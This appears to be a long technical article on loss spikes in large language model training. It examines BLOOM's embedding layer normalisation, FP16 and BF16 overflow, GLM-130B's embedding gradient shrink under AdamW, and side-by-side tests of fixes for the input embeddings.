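BigScience took only the layer normalisation from this recipe. For each token, the model looks up the row $x$ in the embedding table and passes $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ to the first block. The norm's gain and bias add $2d$ parameters, where $d$ is the hidden size. BLOOM's hidden size is 14,336, so the norm adds 28,672 parameters, compared with 3.6 billion in the embedding table. The model already has 141 other layer normalisations, two in each of its 70 blocks and one after the last block. *tr11 176B ML*, BigScience's training notes for the run, reports that the embedding norm caused a small slowdown and used a tiny amount of memory, but gives no figures.

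At the start of training, the embedding norm leaves the first attention sub-layer's input practically unchanged, because a Pre-LN block normalises its input anyway and normalising a vector twice gives the same result as normalising it once. But the norm raises the standard deviation of the embeddings entering the shortcut to about 1, from the $\sqrt{1/(3d)} = 0.0048$ that BigScience used to initialise BLOOM's weights.

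The bound of Takase and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could matter. For the feed-forward network in BLOOM's first block, the constant $C$ is 129,024, and the worst-case growth of the gradient is

$$1 + \frac{129{,}024 \times 0.0048^2}{\sqrt{140}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

This comes to about 54 for embeddings at their initial size and 1.25 for normalised ones. The norm protects the first block's weights from an inflated gradient.

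The effect on the embedding table is the reverse, because the table's gradient also passes back through the new normalisation and grows by a factor of $1/\sigma$, or about 207 at BLOOM's $\sigma$ of 0.0048. With embeddings this small, a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$ matters, lowering the 207 to about 173 and the 54 to about 45. This growth runs counter to the inventors' aim of avoiding extreme gradients in the embedding table. BLOOM also ties its input and output embeddings, so the same rows receive a second gradient from the output end that never passes through the new normalisation.

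The norm could still calm the table in a less direct way. Since the length of a row no longer affects the output, the gradient has no component along the row. A step $\Delta$ at right angles to the row can only lengthen it:

$$\lVert x+\Delta\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta\rVert^2$$

A row that takes large steps therefore grows, its $1/\sigma$ falls, and later gradients shrink. If a bad update makes a row ten times too long, layer normalisation removes the extra length before it reaches the blocks. The growth and the resulting fall in gradients are at most a tendency, because AdamW rescales every weight separately, so its steps are not exactly at right angles to the row, and weight decay shortens the row again. BigScience did not test whether any of this happened in BLOOM.

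The embedding norm is a permanent part of the model, unlike a change to the gradient. Any program that runs BLOOM has to include it, and a team has to add it before training begins, because the blocks are trained on normalised inputs.

### The runs at 104 billion parameters

BigScience designed its first large experiment to provoke instability and did not intend to finish the run. According to the experiment's notes, *tr8-104B-wide*, a model can become unstable by being very deep or very wide, and the team chose width. It gave the model a hidden size of 16,384 and only 32 layers. The ratio of hidden size to layers was therefore 512, compared with the usual 150 to 200.

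This shape is close to the worst case for the bound, which grows with width and shrinks with depth. The software's default initial standard deviation of 0.02 raised the bound further, to about 370-fold gradient growth in the first feed-forward network. Lowering the standard deviation to $\sqrt{2/(5d)}$, about 0.005 at this width, cuts the bound to about 92, and adding an embedding norm cuts it to 1.45. Real gradients stay far below these bounds, but their ranking agrees with what BigScience saw, since no run got past the first few thousand steps until the team lowered the initial standard deviation.

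The runs kept failing after that. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, show one attempt that spiked, partly recovered and then diverged. In others the loss crept upwards without a spike, and each restart made a little progress before diverging again. The account is first-hand, as Bekman was an engineer on the project. Changing AdamW's $\beta$ values, the weight decay or the clipping limit did not make the model stable. Halving the learning rate to 0.00003 helped, but that run had a huge spike at step 11,500 and needed about 2,000 steps to recover.

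The embedding norm was one of the few changes that made a clear difference. *BLOOM* (2022), the main paper on the model, reports that it significantly improved stability in these experiments, and the engineers found it especially useful against spikes from which training would not recover. This is the only direct evidence that the norm stabilised training at BigScience, and it includes neither a count of spikes nor a comparison of matched runs with and without the norm. The norm was also not enough to make the 104-billion-parameter model succeed. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, written by the project's engineers, calls the months spent on that model a complete failure.

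### A measured loss of quality

Before BLOOM's final training run, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, compared design choices on models of 1.3 billion parameters. They trained one model with layer normalisation on the embeddings and one without it on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed English corpus. Both used the study's standard settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0002, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, gradient clipping at 1.0 and tied embeddings. Average accuracy on 27 tasks, with no worked examples given (zero-shot), was 43.46% without the norm and 42.24% with it.

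Guessing alone would score 33.3%, so by lowering the score 1.22 points, the norm removed 12% of the model's improvement over guessing. The same model without the norm had scored 42.79% after 112 billion tokens, so on this measure the norm more than cancelled the benefit of the next 188 billion. Among the study's other comparisons, replacing the activation function raised the score by 0.16 points, and replacing learned position embeddings with ALiBi, which weakens attention with distance, raised it by 1.99.

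Le Scao and colleagues call the penalty significant, but they give only one score for each version, without repeats or error bars. We don't know how much the scores would vary between runs that differed only in random seed, so the second decimal place is unreliable, and even the sign of the effect is less certain than their wording suggests. Dettmers and colleagues had found the opposite at 209 million parameters, where perplexity improved from 16.7 to 16.3. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since one measures perplexity and the other task accuracy, and Dettmers and colleagues' stable embedding layer also changed the initial values. Later side-by-side runs have also cast doubt on the penalty.

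The experiment also doesn't show whether the norm improves stability. The model without it reached 300 billion tokens and got the better score, so there was evidently no ruinous instability to fix at this size. Le Scao and colleagues conclude only that the norm may be worth the lower score if it makes models above 100 billion parameters more stable. *BLOOM* cautions that results from all the tests at 1.3 billion parameters may not carry over to larger models, because other researchers had found that unusually large activations emerge above 6.7 billion. BigScience adopted the norm anyway, because its allocation on a public supercomputer was fixed and a slightly worse model was preferable to a second failed run.

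### What FP16 cannot hold

FP16 can represent values only up to 65,504, so 250 × 250 = 62,500 fits, but 256 × 256 = 65,536 overflows to infinity. BF16 can represent values up to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

Attention can exceed the FP16 limit with ordinary inputs. To decide how much one position should draw on another, the model takes the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key, and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each. In the first 104-billion-parameter design, these vectors had 512 entries. If every entry is 12, the dot product is 512 × 144 = 73,728, which FP16 cannot hold. Dividing by $\sqrt{512}$ would reduce this to about 3,258, but the overflow happens before the division. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (2024), another chapter of Bekman and Foreman's handbook, describes a fix that Corby Rosset proposed during these runs, which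 was to divide the query and the key by $\sqrt[4]{512}$ each before multiplying them. This gives the same result without any intermediate value overflowing.

Loss scaling doesn't help with this kind of overflow, because it multiplies the loss only after the forward pass. By then, an infinite score has already become an undefined value in the softmax and spread to the loss.

Zeng and colleagues ran into the same problem with attention scores while preparing GLM-130B, and found that values on the shortcut can also become extremely large in the deeper layers of a Pre-LN model. An embedding norm doesn't act directly on either. It sets the size of the shortcut once, before the first block, and the blocks can add to it afterwards. BF16 prevents both overflows. The norm and the number format may therefore address different failures, but gradients that grow too much during backpropagation can also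 overflow, and both fixes could help with that.

BF16 has the drawback of being less precise than FP16, with 8 significant binary digits instead of 11. BLOOM's GPUs processed each batch in 128 portions and added up the gradients before taking a step. In BF16, once the sum is 128 times as large as a single addition, the gap between neighbouring numbers is at least half the size of that addition, so rounding badly distorts every further portion. BigScience therefore added the gradients in FP32. This required a buffer of 4 bytes per parameter, twice the size of a 16-bit buffer, or about 14.7 GB on each 80 GB GPU when spread over the 48 GPUs that held one copy of the model. For the same reason, BF16 used about 15% more run-time memory than FP16 in experiments by Zeng and colleagues.

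The GLM-130B team chose FP16 partly because of this, and partly because older GPUs such as Nvidia's V100 do not support BF16. BigScience could not use BF16 at first, because its 104-billion-parameter experiments ran on V100s. It later trained BLOOM on A100s, which support BF16.

### Which change made BLOOM stable?

Between the failed runs and the successful one, BigScience changed nearly everything that could plausibly matter:

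| | 104-billion-parameter runs | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP16 | BF16 |
| Embedding norm | only in later trials | from the start |
| Initial standard deviation | 0.02, later about 0.006 | 0.0048 |
| Hidden size and layers | 16,384 and 32 at first | 14,336 and 70 |
| Position information | learned embeddings at first | ALiBi |
| $\beta_2$ | 0.999, later 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Data | one language, poorly cleaned | 46 languages, much cleaner |
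| Peak learning rate | 0.00006, halved in one trial | 0.00006 |
| Clipping limit | 1.0 at first | 1.0 |

The people involved disagree about which change deserves the credit. *BLOOM* hypothesises that FP16 caused the irreversible divergences, then states that BF16 solved the problem. Hugging Face agrees and calls FP16 a "no-no" for huge models. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* names FP16 and bad data as the two main obstacles, and credits BF16, cleaner data and the embedding norm together. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* counts the smaller initial values among the crucial reasons for success. ALiBi may also have helped, since *BLOOM* reports that it made training smoother.

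*BLOOM* says only that BF16 may have made the embedding norm unnecessary. This was never tested. A test would have required a second BF16 run without the norm, long enough to reach the point where instability usually begins. The actual run occupied 384 GPUs on the same machine for three and a half months.

BigScience's smaller models don't show how much was due to bfloat16 either. The five versions from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters were trained in FP16 and also have the embedding norm, as BigScience's description of one of them, *bloom-1b1* (2022), confirms. All five completed their training on 341 billion tokens, but models of this size can often finish training without such fixes. An earlier BigScience model with 13 billion parameters, whose settings the first 104-billion-parameter run largely copied, had many loss spikes, some of them huge, and recovered quickly every time.

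Evidence from other teams narrows the possibilities a little. FP16 cannot be the whole explanation for the failures at 104 billion parameters, because OPT-175B and GLM-130B are both larger and both finished in FP16. OPT needed repeated restarts, and GLM-130B needed its own changes to the normalisation and the embedding gradient, but neither was hopeless. The extreme width, the initial values or the data must have contributed at BigScience. (One piece of apparent evidence is a mistake. Zeng and colleagues list BLOOM-176B among the models that suffered frequent spikes in FP16. The 176-billion-parameter model never ran in FP16, and the description fits the 104-billion-parameter trials.)

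BF16 does not guarantee a smooth run either. Google's PaLM used it, as Zeng and colleagues note in their comparison of large models, but its loss still spiked roughly 20 times. PaLM had no embedding norm, whereas BLOOM did and had only one spike. However, a single run of each model is weak evidence that the norm made the difference, especially since PaLM has three times as many parameters and used different data and a different optimizer.

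BF16 was probably the main reason BLOOM avoided the irreversible divergences, since it removes a known cause of them. The effect of the embedding norm could be anything from nothing to a substantial reduction in ordinary spikes. BLOOM had one spike, and it recovered in about 200 steps without the team intervening.

### Instability in BF16 and below

BF16 solved FP16's range problem by reducing precision further. This led to the slow divergence that Chen and colleagues traced to 16-bit rounding of the logits. An embedding norm at the input cannot prevent this rounding, because the logits are computed at the model's output.

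Small embeddings are still suspected of causing instability, even after the move away from FP16. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* tracks the size of weights and activations during the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. It suggests that shrinking embeddings and unusually large activations in the early layers may have destabilised the run. It proposes making early-layer activations larger overall while preventing such outliers. An embedding norm would directly make these activations larger, since it cancels any shrinking of the embedding rows before they reach the first block. Ai2 offers these ideas as a hypothesis drawn from one model's history, not as the result of a trial.

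Developers have since moved to 8-bit formats for arithmetic, and instability like that seen with FP16 has returned. *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, a 2025 paper, describes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-style model that trained normally in 8 bits for about 220 billion tokens and then diverged. SwiGLU, an activation function in the feed-forward network, caused this by amplifying outliers until the format could no longer represent them. The problem had not appeared in earlier 8-bit experiments because they were too short, by a factor of up to twenty. A test of 300 billion tokens, the length Le Scao and colleagues used, would have been only just long enough to reveal it.

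Anand and Su (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, report consistent instabilities when training with microscaling formats, a newer family in which a small block of numbers shares one scale factor. Dettmers and colleagues stored AdamW's averages in a similar block-wise way, which made training more stable. But block scaling evidently isn't enough by itself to keep training stable when it is applied to the calculations of the forward and backward passes.

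## How does shrinking the embedding gradient work, and does it matter under Adam?

GLM-130B is a bilingual model that Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI trained in FP16 between May and July 2022. Its developers multiplied the gradient that reaches the input embeddings by 0.1 and report that most loss spikes disappeared. The change takes one line of code, adds almost no training time and adds nothing to the finished model. Its benefit is puzzling because the team trained with AdamW, which largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient. AdamW doesn't cancel a few side effects of the shrinking, but the team didn't report enough to show which of them mattered.

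### A precaution against underflow

The embedding gradient shrink comes from *CogView* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a Transformer with 4 billion parameters that generates images from Chinese captions. Several of the CogView researchers later worked on GLM-130B.

They trained in FP16 on V100 GPUs, and an ordinary Pre-LN model of this size reached an undefined loss within 1,000 steps. They attribute such failures to overflow. They attribute a second kind of failure, in which the loss diverges, to underflow, where small gradients round to zero. They stopped the overflow by rearranging the arithmetic in attention and in the final normalisation, and by adding a second normalisation at the end of each sub-layer (Sandwich-LN). After that they saw no sign of underflow either, but they shrank the embedding gradient as a precaution because it was much larger than the gradients of the other parameters.

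Because of loss scaling, a large gradient in one layer can cause underflow in another. The training software usually raises the scaling factor while all gradients fit into FP16 and lowers it when one overflows, so the largest gradient in the model limits the factor for every layer. Suppose the largest entry is 0.8 and belongs to the embedding table. The factor, normally a power of two, can then be at most 65,536, and the smallest gradient that FP16 can hold is about $9.1 \times 10^{-13}$. If the entry shrinks to 0.08, the factor can rise to 524,288 and the limit falls to $1.1 \times 10^{-13}$, so some small gradients in other layers no longer become zero.

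AdamW doesn't cancel this benefit, because it can enlarge a tiny gradient but can't restore one that has already become zero. However, the benefit exists only in FP16 and only while the embedding table has the largest gradients.

Ding and colleagues add, without giving numbers, that shrinking the gradient seems to slow down embedding learning but did not hurt performance in their experiments.

### One line of code

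Let $x$ be a token's row in the input embedding. Before the row enters the first block, the model computes

$$\tilde x = \alpha\,x + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sg}(x)$$

The function sg (for "stop gradient", `detach` in the PyTorch library) returns its input, but backpropagation treats the result as a constant. In the forward pass, the two parts add up to $x$ again, apart from a possible rounding error in the last digit. In the backward pass, only the first part passes a gradient on to the table:

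$$\nabla_x \mathcal L = \alpha\,\nabla_{\tilde x}\mathcal L$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, an entry of 0.5 enters the block as 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. If the gradient arriving from the block is 2, the table receives 0.2.

Backpropagation reaches the embedding table last, so shrinking the table's gradient leaves the gradients inside the blocks unchanged. The method therefore cannot protect the first block from a gradient inflated by a small shortcut. Takase and colleagues make the same point, and some spikes remained when they tested the method under the name Embed Detach.

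*GPAS* (Chen et al., 2025) does the opposite, scaling activations down in the forward pass while leaving their gradients unchanged. It reports consistent gains in models of 71 million to 1 billion parameters.

Zeng and colleagues call the extra time for the shrink negligible, and a rough count supports this. The shrink takes two multiplications and one addition per entry, or about 75 million operations for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. The forward pass of GLM-130B takes about 530 trillion. The shrink adds no parameters, and because it never changes the forward pass, a team can switch it on or off or change $\alpha$ mid-run.

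### What the GLM-130B team saw

In April 2022, trial runs for GLM-130B failed to converge, with gradient norms above 170 at the input embeddings. According to the project's timeline, the team tried an embedding norm and the gradient shrink and found them "almost equivalent". The timeline gives no figures for this comparison. Zeng and colleagues say they object to the embedding norm because BigScience had measured a loss of quality from it at 1.3 billion parameters, but they report no such measurement of their own.

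Early in training, the embedding layer's gradient norm was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers, and it fluctuated widely. The model's design offers a likely reason. DeepNorm, its variant of Post-LN, multiplies the shortcut by a constant $c$ before adding the sub-layer's output $g(x)$, and then normalises:

$$x' = \mathrm{LN}(c\,x + g(x)), \qquad c = \sqrt{2N}$$

With $N = 70$ blocks, $c$ is about 11.8. If the embedding dominates the sum, backpropagation divides the gradient by $c\sigma$ at the normalisation and multiplies it by $c$ on the shortcut, which leaves a factor of $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the embedding's entries. So small embeddings receive large gradients here too. The inputs to later layers have already been normalised.

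Training usually collapsed a few steps after a spike in the gradient norm, much as in the CLIP experiments. Zeng and colleagues say that abnormal gradients at the embedding layer usually caused these spikes, but this is hard to infer from the norms alone. When one layer's gradient is a hundred times larger than the rest, the total norm is practically that layer's norm, so any visible spike in the total will seem to come from that layer.

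They report that setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 "wipes out most spikes we would have met". They also show that the shrink reduced the scale and variance of the gradient, but this is true by construction. A gradient ten times smaller has a variance a hundred times smaller, even if training goes exactly as before. Only the drop in the number of loss spikes counts as evidence, and they don't say how many there were with and without the shrink.

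The final run covered 400 billion tokens in FP16, with batches of up to 4,224 sequences, a peak learning rate of 0.00008, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$, weight decay of 0.1 and gradient clipping at 1.0. The loss diverged three times, all late in training, and each time it helped to shrink the embedding gradient further. This is a good record for a model of this size in FP16, but gradient shrinking was not the only protection. The team had already been through more than 30 failed trials at this scale, and according to the timeline, training still diverged after the switch to DeepNorm. It succeeded when they computed the attention softmax in FP32.

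The GLM-130B team did not repeat the full run without the shrink, which would have been far too expensive, so the shrink's effects on stability and quality are unmeasured. GLM-130B scored 44.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 43.9 for GPT-3, but the models differ in data, training objective and much else.

It is unclear when the shrink was active. The main text of the GLM-130B paper describes "further shrinking" in response to the late divergences, which implies that $\alpha$ was already below 1. According to the timeline, however, the team met a few spikes in later training and found it useful to reduce the factor "from 1 to 0.1", where 1 means no shrinking. Yuxiao Dong, one of the project's technical advisers, presents the method in the 2023 slides *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试* (roughly, "From GLM-130B to ChatGLM: some attempts") as a way to ease exploding gradients in the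 early phase. The difference matters because a constant factor affects AdamW very differently from a sudden change of factor.

### Why AdamW should cancel the shrink

Multiply every gradient of a weight by $\alpha$, from the first step onwards. The average $m$ is then $\alpha$ times as large, and the average $v$, which tracks squares, is $\alpha^2$ times as large. Without the small constant $\epsilon$, the step is

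$$\eta\,\frac{\alpha\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\,\hat v}} = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

so nothing changes. Weight decay doesn't depend on the gradient at all, and the whole course of training stays the same. *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on training in low precision, states this property and credits it to Kingma and Ba, the inventors of Adam. It holds for any constant positive factor, even a different one for each weight.

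Intuitively, Adam responds to how consistent a gradient is, not to how large it is. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) makes this exact for the case $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, where the step direction can be written as

$$\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{m_t^2 + \beta\,s_t}}$$

with $s_t$ a moving average of the squared difference between each new gradient and the previous value of $m$. Scaling the gradient by 0.1 scales both terms under the root by 0.01 and leaves the ratio unchanged. An embedding gradient that fluctuates wildly relative to its average still does so after the shrink. The measure that predicted loss spikes in the CLIP models, the mean of $g^2/v$, doesn't change either.

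Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not normalise gradient size as Adam does, so setting $\alpha = 0.1$ is the same as using a learning rate ten times lower for the embedding table. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) suggests that large gradients at the embedding layer can make that layer change too much when a pretrained model is fine-tuned with SGD.

The cancellation would explain why shrinking the gradient did no harm in CogView, which also trained with Adam: the embeddings' steps were no smaller, so they didn't learn more slowly. Ding and colleagues saw support for the method in MoCo v3, a 2021 vision model whose developers froze the patch embedding, and Zeng and colleagues also cite this precedent. But freezing is a different intervention, because a frozen layer never moves, while under Adam with $\epsilon = 0$ a layer with $\alpha = 0.1$, or even 0.0001, moves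 at full speed.

The calculations that follow are derivations from the update rule and not findings of the GLM-130B team. They show what the cancellation leaves over.

### The small constant in the denominator

With $\epsilon$ included, the step becomes

$$\frac{\alpha\,\hat m}{\alpha\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} = \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon/\alpha}$$

Shrinking the gradient to a tenth therefore has the same effect as making $\epsilon$ ten times larger for the embedding table, for example from the common setting of $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$.

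How much this matters depends on the size of the gradients. GLM-130B's embedding table has about 130,000 rows of 12,288 entries, or 1.6 billion numbers. If the table's gradient norm is 1, a typical entry is $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and the larger $\epsilon$ reduces the step by less than half a percent. If the norm is 0.01, a typical entry is $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, and the step falls from 96% to 71% of its full size.

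Rare tokens are a special case because their gradients can be much smaller than AdamW's $\epsilon$. If a token occurs once in a batch of 8.7 million tokens, and the gradient at that position has length 1 before averaging, a typical entry of its row's gradient is about $10^{-9}$ afterwards. (GLM-130B predicts only part of each sequence, so its gradients would be somewhat larger.) AdamW can't enlarge such a gradient to a full step and behaves much like plain gradient descent, so the shrink makes the row's steps almost ten times smaller. The figure of 5.8 learning rates for the jump of a returning rare token leaves out $\epsilon$. In batches this large, the jump would be tiny even without the shrink, so the shrink prevents little and makes rare tokens learn even more slowly.

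The choice of $\epsilon$ also varies between code bases, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* notes that some popular ones use $10^{-5}$ by default. With that value and a typical entry of $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, the shrink would cut the step from 71% to 20% of its full size. But a larger $\epsilon$ doesn't seem to be better in itself. The OLMo 2 developers lowered theirs from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ for the whole model, which allowed larger steps early in training, and the gradient norm settled sooner and stayed lower. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* found in ablations that $\epsilon$ made no significant difference to performance. This small effect on the embedding table is unlikely to have removed most of GLM-130B's spikes.

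### Room under the clipping limit

When all gradients are clipped by their joint norm, shrinking the embedding gradient means that clipping reduces the other layers' gradients less. Suppose the embedding table has a gradient norm of 10 and the rest of the model a norm of 1. The joint norm is $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$, so clipping at 1.0 multiplies every gradient by 0.10. If the table's gradient is first shrunk by a factor of 10, both norms are 1, the joint norm is 1.41, and clipping multiplies every gradient by 0.71. The gradient for the rest of the model is then about seven times as large as it was without shrinking. The table's own clipped gradient norm falls only from 1.0 to 0.71, because clipping was already reducing it.

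If the factor stays the same from step to step, AdamW cancels this as well. The exception is when embedding gradients are very large, because clipping can then push the other layers' gradients down towards $\epsilon$. If the gradient for everything outside the embedding table has a norm of 1, a typical entry in GLM-130B, with its 130 billion weights, is $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$. An embedding norm of 170, as in the April trials, would reduce that to $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$ after clipping. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the other layers then take steps of about 62% of their full size, compared with 94% with the shrink. The shrink does change training in this case, but it makes the rest of the model move faster, which would not be expected to stabilise it.

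Clipping also matters when the embedding gradient jumps. Take a run in which the table and the rest both usually have a norm of 0.3, and let the table's gradient grow a hundredfold for one step:

| | Without the shrink | With $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Usual norm of the table's gradient | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Norm during the jump, before clipping | 30 | 3 |
| Clipping factor | 0.033 | 0.33 |
| Table's gradient after clipping | 1.0 (3.3 times the usual) | 1.0 (33 times the usual) |
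| Rest of the model after clipping | 0.01 (a thirtieth of the usual) | 0.10 (a third of the usual) |

The shrink preserves more of the gradient for parameters outside the embedding table. But a single near-zero gradient has little effect on those parameters, because AdamW averages gradients over many steps. Their next update would be about 7% smaller than usual without the shrink and 5% smaller with it.

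Shrinking the gradient makes the abnormal batch move the embedding table itself further, by a total of 5.7 learning rates over the following steps instead of 2.9. Clipping limits the absolute size of a gradient, but the size of an AdamW update depends on how large the gradient is relative to the table's past gradients. Shrinking makes those past gradients smaller too, so a new gradient can be much larger relative to them and still fall under the clipping limit. If a single bad gradient at the embedding were the cause of a loss spike, shrinking all of the table's gradients by the same factor would weaken the protection that clipping gives.

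### Tied embeddings

The cancellation argument assumes that $\alpha$ multiplies the whole gradient of a weight. With weight tying, it multiplies only the part from the input end:

$$\nabla_E\mathcal L = \alpha\,G_{\mathrm{in}} + G_{\mathrm{out}}$$

AdamW can rescale the summed gradient, but it can't restore the original balance between the input and output gradients. Suppose that for some weight in the shared embedding table, the input end contributes a gradient of +4 and the output end one of −1. The sum is +3, so the optimizer lowers the weight. Shrinking the input gradient with $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the sum to 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the output gradient now determines the direction of the update and the optimizer raises the weight.

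An experiment with time series shows the same limit to what Adam can correct. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) trained a model on three data sources whose values had different scales. When the loss depended on scale, Adam removed the risk of divergence, but the sources with larger values still dominated training and the model learned them first. With a scale-invariant loss, the model learned all three together in about 10 steps.

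Shrinking the gradient would therefore have a real effect on training if the input and output embeddings were tied, but the GLM-130B paper doesn't make clear whether they were. Zeng and colleagues mention a word embedding at both ends of the GPU pipeline that held the model, and they removed one block from each end to make room for it. This description fits both tied and untied embeddings, since a pipeline normally stores a copy of a tied table at each end.

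### Changing the factor in the middle of a run

If $\alpha$ changes during training, AdamW needs time to adjust. Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient for a long time, and the team then cuts $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1. Both averages approach their new values, but $m$ gets there sooner because its memory is shorter. With the old gradient set to 1, the step after $t$ more updates is

$$\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} = \frac{0.1 + 0.9\,\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{0.01 + 0.99\,\beta_2^t}}$$

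times the learning rate. For three settings this gives:

| Steps after the cut | $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0.95$ | $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 150 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The first column is GLM-130B's setting. The embedding table's steps fall to about 0.3 of their normal size after about 30 steps, return to about 0.8 after 100, and have almost fully recovered after 150. In total, this loses the equivalent of about 55 normal steps. If the gradient is pure noise instead of steady, the step size falls slightly further, to about 0.23. Cutting $\alpha$ therefore works like temporarily lowering the learning rate for the embedding table alone. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the reduction would last for thousands of steps.

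This assumes that the optimizer keeps its averages when training resumes and that clipping is inactive. If the embedding gradient triggers clipping at every step, as in the example with norms of 10 and 1, the gradient that reaches AdamW falls by less than a third, so the dip is slight. Late in a run, gradient norms are usually below the limit, so the full dip is more likely for GLM-130B's three divergences.

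Published analyses of Adam describe the same lag in general terms. *Why $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (2026) derives a contribution to the step that is proportional to both the difference between the two memories and the rate at which the gradient's size drifts, so it vanishes when the two $\beta$ values are equal. That result covers only this contribution, and the middle column shows that a sudden tenfold cut still produces a dip at equal values, though a much shallower one. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) cites studies in which mismatched memories destabilised the updates, mostly in reinforcement learning and other settings where the data keep changing. It also cites studies in which equal or nearly equal values improved stability.

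Briefly slowing one table could be enough to save a run if the loss diverges because of a passing combination of data and optimizer state. A slowdown of about a hundred steps might get the model past it. The timeline's wording fits this account well, since it describes the cut in $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 as a response to spikes that had already occurred. But the timeline also contains some evidence against it. The team found that reducing the learning rate, which would slow the embedding table along with everything else, was only "sometimes useful", as was skipping noisy batches, whereas the timeline lists the cut in $\alpha$ simply as useful. If slowing the table were the whole explanation, a large enough cut in the learning rate should have worked as reliably. However, with so few incidents, and no record of how large the learning-rate cuts were, the difference could easily be chance. Resuming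 from a checkpoint can also be enough to get past a spike, as it sometimes was for K2-Horizon.

The slowdown happens only once per cut in $\alpha$, so a team that relies on it has to cut $\alpha$ again for the next spike. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 back to 1 is fairly harmless at $\beta_2 = 0.95$, where the steps first dip to 0.78 of their normal size and then peak at 1.11. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the steps would be almost five times their normal size ten steps after the change.

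### The shrink without FP16 or tying

Two of the possible explanations, underflow and tied embeddings, cannot apply to *GEB-1.3B* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a later model that used the shrink. It has 1.3 billion parameters and separate input and output embeddings, and was trained in BF16 on 550 billion tokens. Wu, Zhu and colleagues attribute its frequent loss spikes to the small batch of 320 sequences, which they used because they had only 64 consumer GPUs. Citing the theory that spikes begin when updates to the shallow layers suddenly grow, they multiplied the gradient of those layers by a factor $\alpha$, whose value they don't give.

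They wanted to make these updates smaller, but they used AdamW, under which a constant factor hardly shrinks them. Their $\epsilon$ was $10^{-7}$, ten times the usual value, so the shrink would have slowed weights with very small gradients somewhat more than in a standard setup. Otherwise, the shrink could have made a difference only through clipping, if they used it, or through a change of $\alpha$ during the run.

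The spikes became rarer, but Wu and colleagues introduced three other measures along with gradient shrinking. They replaced batches that set off a spike, skipped the data from 100 to 200 steps before and after the spike, and lowered the learning rate. Their loss curves compare training before and after all four changes.

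## What happened when the input-side fixes were tested side by side?

Takase and colleagues trained models that differed only in how they treated the input embeddings. An embedding norm and scaled embeddings prevented loss spikes, but gradient shrinking did not. Other groups have since tried scaled embeddings with different settings and found much less benefit for stability. BigScience reported that an embedding norm lowers quality, but the evidence is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on the learning rate.

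### The four-way comparison

Takase and colleagues trained Pre-LN models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters, each on about 38 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. They trained in FP16 with a peak learning rate of 0.0005, gradient clipping at 1.0 and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. All versions had the usual small initial values in the sub-layers. For gradient shrinking, they used GLM-130B's factor, $\alpha = 0.1$.

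The baseline and the model with gradient shrinking both had spikes in the loss and in the gradient norm, more often at 1.7 billion parameters than at 350 million. The other two had none. Takase and colleagues judge this from plotted curves and do not count the spikes. They then measured perplexity (lower is better) on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA, which consists of passages whose last word depends on the wider context:

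| | 350M, WikiText | 350M, LAMBADA | 1.7B, WikiText | 1.7B, LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.03 | 24.73 | 22.58 | 15.22 |
| Gradient shrinking | 30.69 | 26.93 | 22.00 | 13.88 |
| Embedding norm | 29.85 | 25.03 | 21.29 | 13.00 |
| Scaled embeddings | 29.86 | 24.37 | 21.29 | 12.53 |

Each row is a single run at each size, so some of these differences could be chance. In *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes*, Nishida, Nishida and Saito (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter baseline five times on 10 billion tokens, and its perplexity had a standard deviation of about 0.5 on both test sets. Two single runs would then typically differ by about 0.7. If the noise is similar here, the norm and the scaling made no measurable difference at 350 million parameters. The paper that reports the runs compared here also gives two WikiText values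 for its 350-million-parameter baseline, 30.03 and 30.35, which differ by more than the norm's advantage.

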